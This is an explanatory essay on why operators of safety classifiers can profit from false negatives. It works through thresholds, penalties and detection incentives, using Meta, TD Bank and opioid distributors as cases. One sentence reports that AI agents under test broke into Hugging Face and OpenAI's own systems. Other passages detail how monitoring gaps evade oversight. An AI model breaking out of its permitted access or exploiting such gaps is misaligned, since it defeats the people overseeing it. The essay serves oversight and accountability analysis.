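# When the party running a safety classifier gains from its false negatives

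## What a safety classifier does, and how its operator can gain when it misses

A safety classifier, also called a detector or monitor, is software that scores how likely something is to be harmful. It may score a post, an advertisement, a user account, a request to a chatbot, or a step that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) is about to take. Social media companies use classifiers to find fraud and abuse, and AI companies use them to block dangerous requests and watch their own agents. The operator is the company that runs the classifier and decides what to do with flagged items. An overseer is a regulator, court, auditor or other outsider who wants violations found.

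The operator of a safety classifier has a conflict of interest. It chooses the classifier, pays for it and keeps the records of how well it works, but it often earns more, or avoids cost and embarrassment, when the classifier misses a violation.

### From score to record

Suppose a new advertiser on a social network submits an advertisement promising investors a return of 10 percent a week. The classifier compares the text, the age of the account and the payment details with past frauds, and produces a score between 0 and 1, say 0.80. If the classifier is calibrated, this score is a probability, and about 80 percent of advertisements that score 0.80 are fraudulent. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and then a score of 0.80 means only that the advertisement looks more likely to be fraudulent than one scoring 0.70.

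The operator acts only when the score is above a threshold. It would stop this advertisement with a threshold of 0.75 but let it run with a threshold of 0.95. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95 percent certain of fraud, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described in 2025.

Some operators then pass the case to a human reviewer, who checks the advertisement against a written policy. Whether the advertisement keeps running while it waits in the queue makes a large difference. At the largest platforms, people now do less of this work. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written from inside Meta, reports that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a human, and that staff sample the decisions afterwards to estimate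 their quality.

The operator then acts on the decision. It may block the advertisement, close the account or just show the advertisement to fewer people. With a chatbot it may refuse the request, and with an agent it may pause the job. Finally, the operator records this in a log or as a number in a public report, and sometimes in a notice to an authority.

A violation can get past any of these steps. The classifier may score it too low, the threshold may be set above its score, the reviewer may never reach it, or the action may be too mild to matter. The result is the same for the person who loses money, and each of these counts as a miss, or false negative.

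### Four outcomes, and what operators publish about them

Suppose the network receives 100,000 advertisements in a week, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and the operator acts on scores above 0.95. The result might look like this.

| | Operator acts | Operator lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 (true positives) | 600 (false negatives, or misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 10 (false positives) | 98,990 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
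| Total | 410 | 99,590 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real violations, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of real violations that the operator catches, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40 percent. Medical researchers use the same table to judge diagnostic tests and also call recall *sensitivity*, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* explains. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 400 out of 410, or nearly 98 percent.

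When harmful cases are rare, a high accuracy figure can be worthless. The operator in the table decides 99.4 percent of its cases correctly, but software that never flagged anything would be correct in 99 percent of them.

Precision has a different weakness, which is that it counts only the cases the operator flagged and so ignores the 600 misses. *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* points out that it uses only half the information in the table. Agarwal and colleagues note that platforms typically report precision, which they measure by having experts audit a random sample of enforcement decisions. The operator in the example could therefore publish a truthful figure of 98 percent while letting through three out of every five frauds. To measure recall, it would have to search the 99,590 advertisements it allowed, of which about one in 166 is a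 fraud.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, recommends adjusting the threshold to balance filtering too much against protecting too little. Suppose the operator in the example lowers its threshold to 0.5 and now flags 1,000 advertisements, of which 800 are frauds. Recall doubles to 80 percent and precision falls to 80 percent. The operator catches 400 more frauds and wrongly blocks 190 more honest advertisements.

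Calibrated scores also let the operator estimate how many frauds it is missing. The classifier gives 590 advertisements scores between 0.5 and 0.95. Each score is a probability, so their sum, about 400, is the expected number of frauds among them. An operator that keeps its threshold at 0.95 would therefore have a good idea of how many of the 590 are fraudulent, without knowing which ones.

### Four gains from a miss

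The most obvious gain is revenue, since fraudsters pay for advertisements just as honest shops do. Horwitz and Tham reported that Meta had internally projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta has since called that estimate rough and overly inclusive. A platform can also profit from missing much milder violations. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires creators to label AI-generated work and runs a detector to catch those who do not. In the model, the detector's accuracy does not affect the platform's profit while AI-generated work is worth little. Once such work becomes valuable enough, a more accurate detector strictly lowers profit because it limits the supply of good AI-generated material.

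A miss also spares the operator review work and delay. Each flag can take up a reviewer's time and lead to an appeal, and in the example the lower threshold raises the number of flags from 410 to 1,000. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that safety filters can add latency, which may slow a chatbot's answers. A monitor that halts an AI agent until someone reviews its work can leave expensive computers idle.

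Some legal duties begin only when the operator knows something, so a better detector triggers them more often and a miss can keep them from arising. US federal law, in wording from the U.S. Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*, requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The same section of the U.S. Code (2022) fines providers for knowing and wilful failures to report but does not require them to monitor their users, so a provider that never looks may have nothing to report. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has a similar trigger. In the text that CounselStack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. There are decent reasons for drafting laws this way, since it is hard to punish a company for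 failing to report what it did not know, and a duty to monitor everyone would raise other objections.

The remaining gain is a clean public record. Published counts include only the violations that somebody found, so an operator that searches harder can look worse than a rival that searches less. Outsiders may also test a platform themselves, and the operator can look better by searching where they search. According to Reuters, Meta staff repeated the searches that Japanese regulators were making in its public library of advertisements and deleted the apparent scams that came up, so that regulators and journalists would not find them. Meta replies that this is not misleading, because the deleted advertisements disappear from its platforms too. That may well be true, but the searches would still no longer give a fair idea of how many scams remained elsewhere.

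### What pulls the other way

Misses also harm operators, and few would pay for a classifier if they didn't. Users cheated by fraudsters may leave, and so may advertisers who don't want to appear beside them. One reason Meta works against scams, according to its spokesman Andy Stone, is that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. Misses can also damage an operator's reputation. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes workshops with 33 content moderation professionals, one of whom observed that news of a bad decision travels quickly, whether the company removed something harmless or left up something harmful. An AI developer has a further motive to prevent misses, because its own software can harm it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face and, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026),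 into OpenAI's own internal systems.

How much detection these pressures buy is less certain. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a marketplace that tells buyers which sellers are good. Buyers put up with some bad sellers whom the platform has passed as good, but beyond a certain rate their trust collapses and the platform's revenue falls to zero. Below that rate something odd happens. As long as the platform recognises every good seller and accurate information costs nothing, its profit is the same whether it passes no bad sellers or a fair number of them. (The label at issue is "good seller", so the paper counts these errors as false positives; for anyone hunting bad sellers they are misses.)

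The paper presents this as fairly encouraging, because perfect accuracy is among the platform's most profitable choices. It is less encouraging when detection costs money, as it does in practice. An operator that earns the same at every error rate below the limit has reason to settle for the cheapest one. Trust would then keep misses below the limit but do little to reduce them further. Real buyers presumably leave more gradually than those in the model, which would give the operator some reason to improve even while it is below the limit.

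Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics, properly applied, shows how to hold platforms accountable for harm while preserving their social benefits. They disagree with the many American judges and lawmakers who have assumed that market pressure makes it unnecessary to hold platforms liable for what bad actors do on them.

### Why nobody has to intend it

The company can make these four gains without anyone there wanting fraud to succeed. Suppose a manager must choose between the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.5. The lower one stops 400 more frauds. It also blocks 190 honest advertisers, who will complain, and removes the revenue from all 590, which will show in the quarter's figures. The victims of the 400 frauds are scattered among the public, and most of their losses will never appear in the figures the manager answers for. A conscientious manager with a revenue target could easily leave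 the threshold at 0.95.

Budget rules can have the same effect if they count the loss of a fraudster's payments the same way as the loss of an honest customer's. According to the documents that Horwitz and Tham described, Meta's team for vetting suspect advertisers could not take actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, and that limit included revenue lost from blocking scam advertisements as well as from blocking harmless ones by mistake. Meta says the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

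Several of Blackwell's participants described the drift from the inside. One said that at Facebook anything that reduces harm also reduces engagement, which everyone in the company is trying to raise. Another said that wrong removals bring complaints at once, while the damage from leaving things alone builds slowly and is hard to quantify, which results in "an implicit bias, where we tend to do nothing". The participants have their own frustrations with their employers and with the platforms, so their opinions are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how large its effect is.

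Not every miss comes from the operator's incentives. Some material is hard to judge, and one participant said that in one of the biggest datasets about a third of the people labelling examples disagree even about what others have rated toxic. Another doubted that money was the main obstacle, given the billions that Facebook had already spent. This makes the conflict of interest difficult to prove in any particular case, because an outsider may have the same scant evidence whether the classifier could not find a fraud or the operator preferred not to look for it.

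### When honest detection is the best choice

Economists call a rule incentive-compatible when those subject to it do best for themselves by acting honestly. Under such a rule, the operator of a safety classifier profits most by looking for violations properly and reporting what it finds, so the rule does not depend on the operator's good character.

A fine for every violation that an operator reports would fail this test. In the example, an operator that found and reported 800 frauds would pay twice as much as one that found 400 among the same advertisements, so the rule would reward operators for using a worse classifier. A fine for every fraud that reaches a victim comes closer to passing, but it works only if outsiders discover enough of those frauds for the expected fine to exceed what the operator saves by missing them.

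Incentive compatibility can also be weak or strong. In the marketplace model, perfect accuracy is only weakly incentive-compatible, because the platform loses nothing by it but a less accurate platform would earn just as much. Where detection costs money, a rule has to make honest detection strictly more profitable than the alternatives. Candidate rules include outside audits, publication of thresholds and error rates, liability for harm that the classifier missed, and lower penalties for operators that report themselves. Each has to affect a calculation that the operator already makes, explicitly or not, when it sets the threshold.

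## How the operator's costs and revenue set the alarm threshold

The best threshold depends on the costs of a miss and of a wrongful removal. The operator and the rest of society bear different shares of those costs, so their best thresholds can differ even when they agree exactly on how likely an account is to be fraudulent.

### The best threshold for society

Suppose a calibrated classifier puts the probability that an account's owner is a fraudster at p. Let H be the harm a fraudster does if the account stays open, and V the value that disappears when the operator removes an honest account. Keeping the account costs society p × H on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × V. Removal is the better choice when

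p × H > (1 − p) × V, which is the same as p > V / (V + H).

If an honest account is worth $1,000 and a fraudster does $9,000 of harm, society's threshold is 1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000), or 0.10. Keeping an account that scores 0.20 would cost society $1,800 on average and removing it would cost $800, so it should be removed. An account that scores 0.05 should stay, because keeping it would cost $450 on average and removing it would cost $950.

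Under this rule the operator removes many accounts that are probably honest. Of ten accounts that score 0.10, on average nine are honest and together worth $9,000, and the tenth would do $9,000 of harm, so society breaks even. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a standard source for this calculation, gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate. The same reasoning is common in medicine. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a doctor who treats patients above a threshold of 0.1 accepts nine false positives for each true positive.

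Many people use a threshold of 0.5 by default, which is right only if a false positive and a false negative cost the same. Researchers often assume this without saying so. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reports that accuracy is the dominant measure in papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two AI conferences, and shows that using it is justified only under the same assumption.

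### The best threshold for the operator

The operator's calculation has different entries. Let R be the revenue it loses by removing an account. It loses R whether the owner is honest or not, because a fraudster's payments stop too. Let L be the penalty it can expect, on average, for each fraudster it keeps. L covers fines and compensation, and also any other loss that fraud causes the operator, such as users who leave. Keeping the account brings in R − p × L on average and removing it brings in nothing, so the operator removes it only when

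p × L > R, which is the same as p > R / L.

To keep the example simple, let R also be $1,000, so that the operator collects the whole value of an honest account.

| | Result for society | Result for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an honest account | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Keep a fraudster | −$9,000 | +$1,000 − L |
| Remove either | $0 | $0 |

If L is $500, the operator makes $500 from every fraudster it keeps, so it does best by removing nobody, even accounts it knows to be fraudulent. The formula gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. Elkan's general rule is that there is never a reason to choose one action if another costs no more whatever the truth turns out to be. Removal is worthwhile only when L is larger than R. With L at $2,000 the operator's threshold is 0.50, and with L equal to the full harm of $9,000 it is 1,000 / 9,000, or 0.111.

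### Why the penalty should include the revenue

An operator that pays for all the harm still has a slightly higher threshold than society because it keeps the fraudster's $1,000. It loses $8,000 on each fraudster, while society loses $9,000. If the operator must also surrender the revenue, L rises to $10,000 and it loses $9,000 on each fraudster. Every entry in its column of the table then matches society's, and its threshold is exactly 0.10.

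Whether the extra $1,000 belongs in the penalty depends on whether the fraudster's payment counts as a benefit to society. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, the founding essay of the modern economics of law enforcement, subtracts an offender's gain from the harm of the offence. If catching offenders is free and certain, the best fine in his model equals the harm. Here, the gain is the operator's revenue. If it counts, a fraudster costs society only $8,000 and society's threshold becomes 0.111. Khan and Wright (2021), in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, also treat a platform's lost advertising revenue as a cost to society, and a fine equal to the harm is enough in their model too.

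Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubts that society places any value on what offenders gain, because it has declared those gains illicit. That objection seems strong for fraud, where money from earlier victims may well pay for new advertisements.

The difference between 0.10 and 0.111 is small, but it grows with the customer's value. Suppose an advertiser is worth $10,000 to both the operator and society if honest, and would still do $9,000 of harm if fraudulent. Society's threshold is 10,000 / 19,000, or about 0.53. An operator that pays only for the harm would make $1,000 from this advertiser even if it were certainly fraudulent, so the operator would never remove it. Adding the revenue to the penalty would lower the operator's threshold to society's 0.53.

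A flat penalty also produces the wrong threshold when harms differ. If a fraudster with a $1,000 account could do $99,000 of harm, society's threshold for that account would be 0.01, but an operator facing a flat penalty of $10,000 would still use 0.10. Stigler similarly argues that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

### When most misses stay hidden

So far L has been an average over all the fraudsters the operator keeps, including those nobody traces back to it. In Becker's analysis, an offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a certain $100 fine.

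Suppose that only 5 percent of misses are discovered. For the operator to expect a penalty of $10,000 per miss, the penalty for each discovered miss must be $10,000 / 0.05, or $200,000. A court that looked only at the case before it might choose $10,000, since that would cover the harm and take back the revenue. The operator would then expect to pay only $500 per miss and would not remove anyone.

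It is reasonable to assume that a large operator is indifferent to risk, because its total penalties will not vary much from year to year. If it misses 1,000 fraudsters a year, it can expect about 50 discoveries and about $10 million in penalties. A small company might fear a single $200,000 penalty more than the penalty's average cost would suggest. Becker shows that offenders who dislike risk respond more to a larger fine than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, while those who enjoy risk do the reverse.

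Raising the statutory penalty looks cheaper than finding more misses, because it doesn't require paying more investigators. Becker thought this might explain why governments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished severely and caught few offenders. But he also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and a court could easily consider $200,000 disproportionate for a fraud that did $9,000 of damage.

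The operator also partly controls the chance of discovery, since it keeps the records. If it cuts that chance from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the expected penalty on a $200,000 fine falls to $5,000 and the operator's threshold doubles to 0.20. At 0.5 percent the expected penalty is $1,000, no more than the revenue, and the operator again has no reason to remove anyone. A larger penalty can encourage concealment as well as detection, because the operator saves more by hiding each miss.

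### Working backwards from a threshold

An outsider who knows an operator's threshold can work out how the operator weighs wrongful removals against misses. If the operator acts above a threshold t, it behaves as if a wrongful removal were t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss. At the 95 percent threshold Reuters reported at Meta, this ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, so the operator acts as if removing one honest account were as bad as keeping 19 fraudsters.

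Medical researchers make this inference about patients and doctors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the reverse of the 95 percent rule: a doctor who treats anyone with a risk of 5 percent or more is acting as if an untreated disease were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

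In the example, where an honest account is worth $1,000, a threshold of 0.95 would suit society only if a fraudster did about $53 of harm. It would suit the operator if L were about $1,053, barely more than the revenue. The threshold alone doesn't show whether the operator believes that fraud does little harm or knows that it does $9,000 of harm and expects to pay for very little of it.

An outsider could estimate an operator's unpublished threshold from enough of its individual decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) calls this inverse decision theory and explains how to recover a decision maker's relative costs from its yes-or-no choices. Uncertain cases are the useful ones, because almost any operator facing a serious penalty would remove an account that is 99.9 percent certain to be fraudulent. If the operator keeps an account that is 90 percent certain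 to be fraudulent, its threshold must be above 90 percent.

All of this assumes calibrated scores. If only 70 percent of the accounts that score 0.95 are fraudulent, the ratio at that threshold is 70 to 30, or about 2.3, and the operator is much less tolerant of fraud than it appears. Errors like this are common in guard models, the classifiers that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing guard models as overconfident. It reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 14 percentage points for one of them, Qwen3Guard, and 9 points for the paper's own model.

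With some classifiers, we can infer almost nothing from the operator's choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons in words before deciding, and 99.8 percent of its scores were at zero or one. An operator using it would flag nearly the same requests with a threshold of 0.10 as with one of 0.95.

A threshold's meaning can also change when the operator uses the classifier somewhere new. In an experiment described in *UniGuard* (2026), researchers set a confidence threshold at which an uncalibrated model would decide 80 percent of cases by itself. On three unfamiliar sets of tests, the same threshold let it decide only 34 to 42 percent. A change in the base rate is enough to make scores wrong. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of frauds and honest accounts, its scores may be correct for that mixture but not for another.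 Elkan gives a formula for correcting them. If only 1 percent of real accounts are fraudulent, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a true probability of about 16 percent. An operator that acted on uncorrected scores above 0.95 would then have an effective threshold of about 0.16, fairly close to society's threshold of 0.10.

The inference also assumes that the operator can only remove the account or leave it alone. Suppose it can also restrict the account, which costs an honest owner $100 and reduces a fraudster's harm from $9,000 to $1,800. Society then does best if the operator restricts accounts whose probability of fraud is above about 0.014 and removes them only above 0.33. Someone who saw only the removal threshold would conclude that the operator treats a miss as twice as bad as a wrongful removal, when in this example it is nine times as bad. A high threshold for the harshest action is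 therefore weak evidence of neglect unless we also know what the operator does with accounts just below it.

A fixed budget has a similar effect. If the budget covers action on only 500 accounts a week, the operator will act on the 500 with the highest scores. The lowest of those scores becomes the threshold, and it depends on the budget rather than on how the operator weighs the two mistakes.

### What a better classifier is worth

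The operator's payoffs also determine how much it will spend on detection. Suppose a new classifier could identify with certainty 100 more fraudsters whom the old one could not tell from honest customers. Removing them would save society $900,000. For each one removed, the operator would avoid the penalty L but lose the revenue R, a gain of L − R.

| Expected penalty for each miss (L) | Operator's threshold | Value to the operator of identifying 100 more fraudsters |
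|---|---|---|
| $500 | removes nobody | $0 |
| $2,000 | 0.50 | $100,000 |
| $5,000 | 0.20 | $400,000 |
| $9,000 | 0.111 | $800,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.10 | $900,000 |

If the new classifier costs $600,000, society should want it, but the operator will buy it only if L is above $7,000. An operator with an expected penalty of $5,000 removes accounts at a fairly low threshold but would still turn the new classifier down.

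Hua and Spier (2023), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, derive the same condition in a model where the platform chooses its prices as well as its spending on detection. When prices alone cannot keep harmful firms away, the platform looks for them only if it loses money on each one it keeps, and its effort rises with its liability. In the model, the cost of detection rises steeply as detection approaches perfection, so even the level of effort that is best for society leaves some harmful firms on the platform.

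A low penalty also affects which improvements the operator prefers. Saving 100 honest accounts from wrongful removal is worth $100,000 both to society and to any operator that would otherwise have removed them. Catching 100 more fraudsters is worth $900,000 to society but only $100,000 to an operator with an L of $2,000. That operator's engineers could spend years making the classifier more accurate, mostly by reducing wrongful removals, with little change in the number of fraudsters it misses.

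The source of revenue can matter even without fines. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, model a platform that removes extreme posts to please its users. Better moderation technology raises the platform's profit if it charges for subscriptions, but not necessarily if it sells advertising, where revenue is proportional to the number of users. They conclude that a platform's limited ability to identify extreme posts can be a strategic choice. Their model concerns posts that users dislike reading rather than frauds, but it is a reason for caution when an advertising company blames its misses on imperfect technology.

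### When the penalty is too high

Penalties can also make the operator remove too many accounts. Suppose lawmakers set the penalty at $200,000 because only 5 percent of misses are discovered, and outside investigators later improve enough to find half of them. L rises to $100,000 and the operator's threshold falls to 0.01, so it now removes accounts that score 0.05. For every 1,000 of these accounts, society avoids $450,000 of harm from 50 fraudsters and loses $950,000 from the removal of 950 honest accounts. A penalty set high to make up for poor discovery therefore has to be lowered as discovery improves.

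The operator would also overspend on detection, because identifying 100 more fraudsters would be worth $9.9 million to it, eleven times what those fraudsters cost society. Hua and Spier find that even liability for the full harm, without any multiplier, can lead a platform to search too hard. Their result depends partly on counting harmful firms' profits in social welfare, which Stigler would dispute.

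An operator can also remove too many accounts at the apparently correct penalty if it bears only part of the loss from removing an honest account. Suppose the account is still worth $1,000 to society, but the operator earns only $500 from it and the owner loses the other $500. A penalty equal to the harm plus the revenue is now $9,500, and the operator's threshold is 500 / 9,500, or about 0.05. Requiring the operator to pay $500 to each honest owner whose account it removes would restore the threshold of 0.10. The overseer would then need to find the operator's false positives as well as its misses, but honest owners would help because they have good reason to complain.

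## Other ways an operator ends up missing violations

An operator that sets a low flagging threshold can still fail to stop most violations, because the threshold affects only the cases the classifier scores and helps only if someone acts on the flags. Suppose the classifier flags 90 percent of the violations it scores. If only half of all violations pass through it, reviewers reach 80 percent of the flags, and the response stops the harm in 70 percent of the cases they reach, the operator stops 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 25 percent, of all violations. A perfect classifier would raise that to only 28 percent.

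### TD Bank's guilty plea

US banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report them to the Treasury. Large banks use software that flags transactions under a set of rules, each with its own dollar threshold, and staff review the flagged transactions. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate reports of large cash transactions and launder money.

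As part of the plea, the bank admitted everything in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its software did not check 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92 percent of its transactions by number and 74 percent by value. Most of them were presumably ordinary payments, so the 92 percent doesn't measure how much crime the software missed. But three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank.

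This resulted from a policy that the bank called the "flat cost paradigm". Senior executives expected every department, including the one responsible for catching launderers, to keep its budget the same from year to year. The bank spent less on this work in the United States in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 percent.

The criminal penalties came to $1.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The ABA Banking Journal (2024) puts the total at $3.1 billion, including what the bank agreed to pay two banking regulators and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) goes into more detail than the plea. The additional facts are FinCEN's findings, which TD neither admitted nor denied.

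### Where violations get through

First, the operator may never run the detector on some of its activity. TD's software skipped domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques, and transfers between accounts at TD itself. An outsider would still have seen a system producing plenty of alerts. Reading the bank's internal assessments would not have helped much, because FinCEN found that several wrongly listed the electronic transfers as covered. Comparing the total value of all transactions with the total that the software checked would have exposed the gap. TD made a similar comparison when it tested a replacement system, which would have checked roughly $1 trillion more in wire transfers over five and a half months. An AI company would have a similar gap if it monitored its customers' agents but not its own research jobs.

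The operator can also define a violation so narrowly that hardly anything qualifies. In 2020 TD began applying two of its rules to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. The rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but the bank did not let customers send more than $10,000 by Zelle in any 30 days. The Department of Justice concluded that the rules covered activity that effectively could not occur. TD nevertheless told a regulator that it was monitoring Zelle, and an outsider who saw only a list of rules would have believed it. Anyone who knew both the rules' thresholds and the bank's limit on Zelle payments could have spotted the problem quickly. An overseer could also have exposed it by sending a known suspicious pattern of payments through Zelle and waiting for an alert.

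A cap on review staff causes missed violations even when the software works. FinCEN found that TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018. The age of the unreviewed alerts, together with the number of staff, would have shown an outsider that reviewers were falling behind, whereas the number of alerts alone might have looked like a sign of vigilance.

A shortage of reviewers also makes managers reluctant to look for more violations. TD had a list of countries it considered high-risk, but its software effectively monitored transactions with only some of them. Managers approved changes to the software's rules only if the number of alerts would stay the same or fall. According to FinCEN, adding all the high-risk countries to the rules for cash machine withdrawals would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250 percent.

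Even a violation that a reviewer confirms can continue if the response is mild or slow. Between 2018 and 2021, TD customers received more than $5 billion while requests from the bank's investigators to close their accounts were pending. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed the requests to close retail accounts. Police who read the bank's reports on such customers would have thought the bank was doing its job, unless they checked how much money moved through some of the reported accounts afterwards. A limit on how much revenue enforcement may cost, like the one Reuters reported at Meta, can also delay or soften the response.

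Misses also last longer when nobody samples the cases that the detector did not flag. Banks can check whether any transactions just below a rule's threshold deserved a report. In 2018 a TD executive told an internal committee that the bank ran this test on every rule, and contrasted TD with another bank that had stopped doing so and had just settled with the Justice Department. TD had effectively stopped by then too, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested one of its roughly 40 rules. An outsider would see few known misses at such an operator, and perhaps high precision. Asking for the latest sample of unflagged cases would expose the problem, because an operator without one cannot know its recall. Testing below the threshold would still not have found launderers who used payments that no rule covered.

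Finally, the records may not show who did what. Da Ying Sze, who pleaded guilty in 2022, laundered more than $470 million through TD, largely by depositing cash in other people's accounts. The bank reported the deposits, but it failed to name Sze as the depositor in more than 500 reports covering over $400 million. An investigator would have found the expected reports about various account holders, with nothing to connect them. Branch video would have exposed the omission, and one photograph shows Sze depositing cash while the account holder sits in the background. If an operator deletes records, an outsider has even less evidence. Deleting log entries unnoticed would be much harder if the operator had to number them and immediately send copies to an outsider.

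### The labelling problem

An operator learns which cases are violations mainly by reviewing them. If it reviews only flagged cases, its data contain almost no known misses. In the earlier advertising example, the operator's records would contain the 400 frauds it caught and none of the 600 it missed. Recall calculated from these records would be 100 percent, but true recall is 40 percent.

If engineers retrain the classifier on these records, the new version will miss the same kinds of fraud. Training requires examples of harmless advertisements as well as fraudulent ones, and engineers would most naturally take the harmless ones from the 99,590 that the operator allowed. Because these include the 600 frauds, the new classifier learns to treat similar advertisements as harmless. Training only on the 410 advertisements that were flagged and reviewed doesn't solve the problem, because they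 include none of the frauds that the old classifier missed.

The operator also can no longer use calibrated scores to estimate how many frauds it misses. The old classifier's scores for the week added up to about 1,000 frauds, but the new one's will add up to about 400, because its training data contain only that many. The new scores will look well calibrated when checked against the operator's own labels.

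TD's software used fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the bank had a similar problem when it adjusted them. According to FinCEN, the bank's early adjustments focused on reducing false positives and on the share of alerts that led to a report to the Treasury. That share is a kind of precision, and a bank can raise it by switching off a rule that produces many false alarms, even if the same rule also finds launderers whom no other rule would catch. An internal review in 2017 recommended that the bank also focus on catching real violations.

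Operators learn of some misses without sampling, because victims complain or the police make inquiries. In 2021 a TD employee manually reported some transactions, and the analyst who investigated found signs of human trafficking that no rule had flagged, some of them in Zelle payments. Such reports are valuable, but they favour violations that somebody happens to notice. A random sample of unflagged cases is more representative, but it takes a lot of work when violations are rare.

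### Opioid distributors that set their own limits

US law requires the companies that supply pharmacies with opioids to look for suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The law lets each company design its own detector. *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), a federal appeals court's opinion in a lawsuit by two local governments, describes the detectors used by the three largest distributors. Each distributor set a monthly limit for every pharmacy and held for review any order that reached the limit. AmerisourceBergen's limit was three times the pharmacy's average over the previous four months. Cardinal Health used four times the average for pharmacies of a similar size, and McKesson used a multiple of the pharmacy's past purchases.

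A limit based on a customer's own history can rise as fast as the customer's orders. Under AmerisourceBergen's formula, a pharmacy that usually bought 10,000 pills a month could order nearly 30,000 without being flagged. If it did so for four months and AmerisourceBergen then recalculated the limit, the new limit would be nearly 90,000.

The distributors also raised limits for individual pharmacies, often when a pharmacy was about to exceed its limit. In one email, an AmerisourceBergen employee warned certain pharmacies that they were close to their limits and let them ask for higher ones, so that the company would not have to report "a bunch of orders" to the DEA. Some McKesson employees testified that they investigated before raising a limit, while others called the increases "almost automatic".

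Flagged orders did not always lead to reports. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen recorded 775 over-limit orders from one pharmacy and reported 16 of them as suspicious. The company may have reported too few, but its reviewers may have had good reasons to clear many of the rest, and the two counts alone don't show how many it should have reported.

These facts come from documents and testimony at the trial, but the local governments have not proved that the distributors are liable. The trial judge, David Faber, ruled in 2022 that the companies had substantially complied with their duties. Keenan and two other appeal judges overturned that decision in October 2025, because Faber had misread those duties and had not addressed much of the evidence about raised limits. They also accepted that raising a limit did not explicitly break any DEA rule, and that the agency had seen the monitoring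 programmes without objecting to their design. Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026 (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules*).

The Department of Justice (2022) made similar allegations in a separate complaint against AmerisourceBergen, including that it used high thresholds and sometimes raised them on request. A complaint presents only one side's case, but AmerisourceBergen (2022) itself told pharmacies that it would flag more orders from July 2022 under new injunctive terms. The company could evidently flag more when it had to, although that doesn't prove that its earlier limits were unlawful.

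### Telling a motivated gap from an honest one

Every monitoring system has gaps, and often they aren't deliberate. An overseer can better judge whether a gap is deliberate by finding out who knew about it. TD's staff proposed monitoring domestic electronic transfers after a risk assessment in 2012, and an executive turned them down. Other employees raised the matter in 2019 and 2020, again without success, so by then the bank could hardly call the gap an oversight.

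Ignorance does not always excuse a company, because a company can arrange not to know. FinCEN explains that in civil cases under the US bank reporting law, reckless disregard and wilful blindness both count as wilful, and the government need not prove a bad purpose. Some ignorance does look like carelessness. A TD executive regularly received reports in which companies linked to Sze stood out for their huge purchases of bank cheques. She said she had not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were also getting them, but she was the only recipient.

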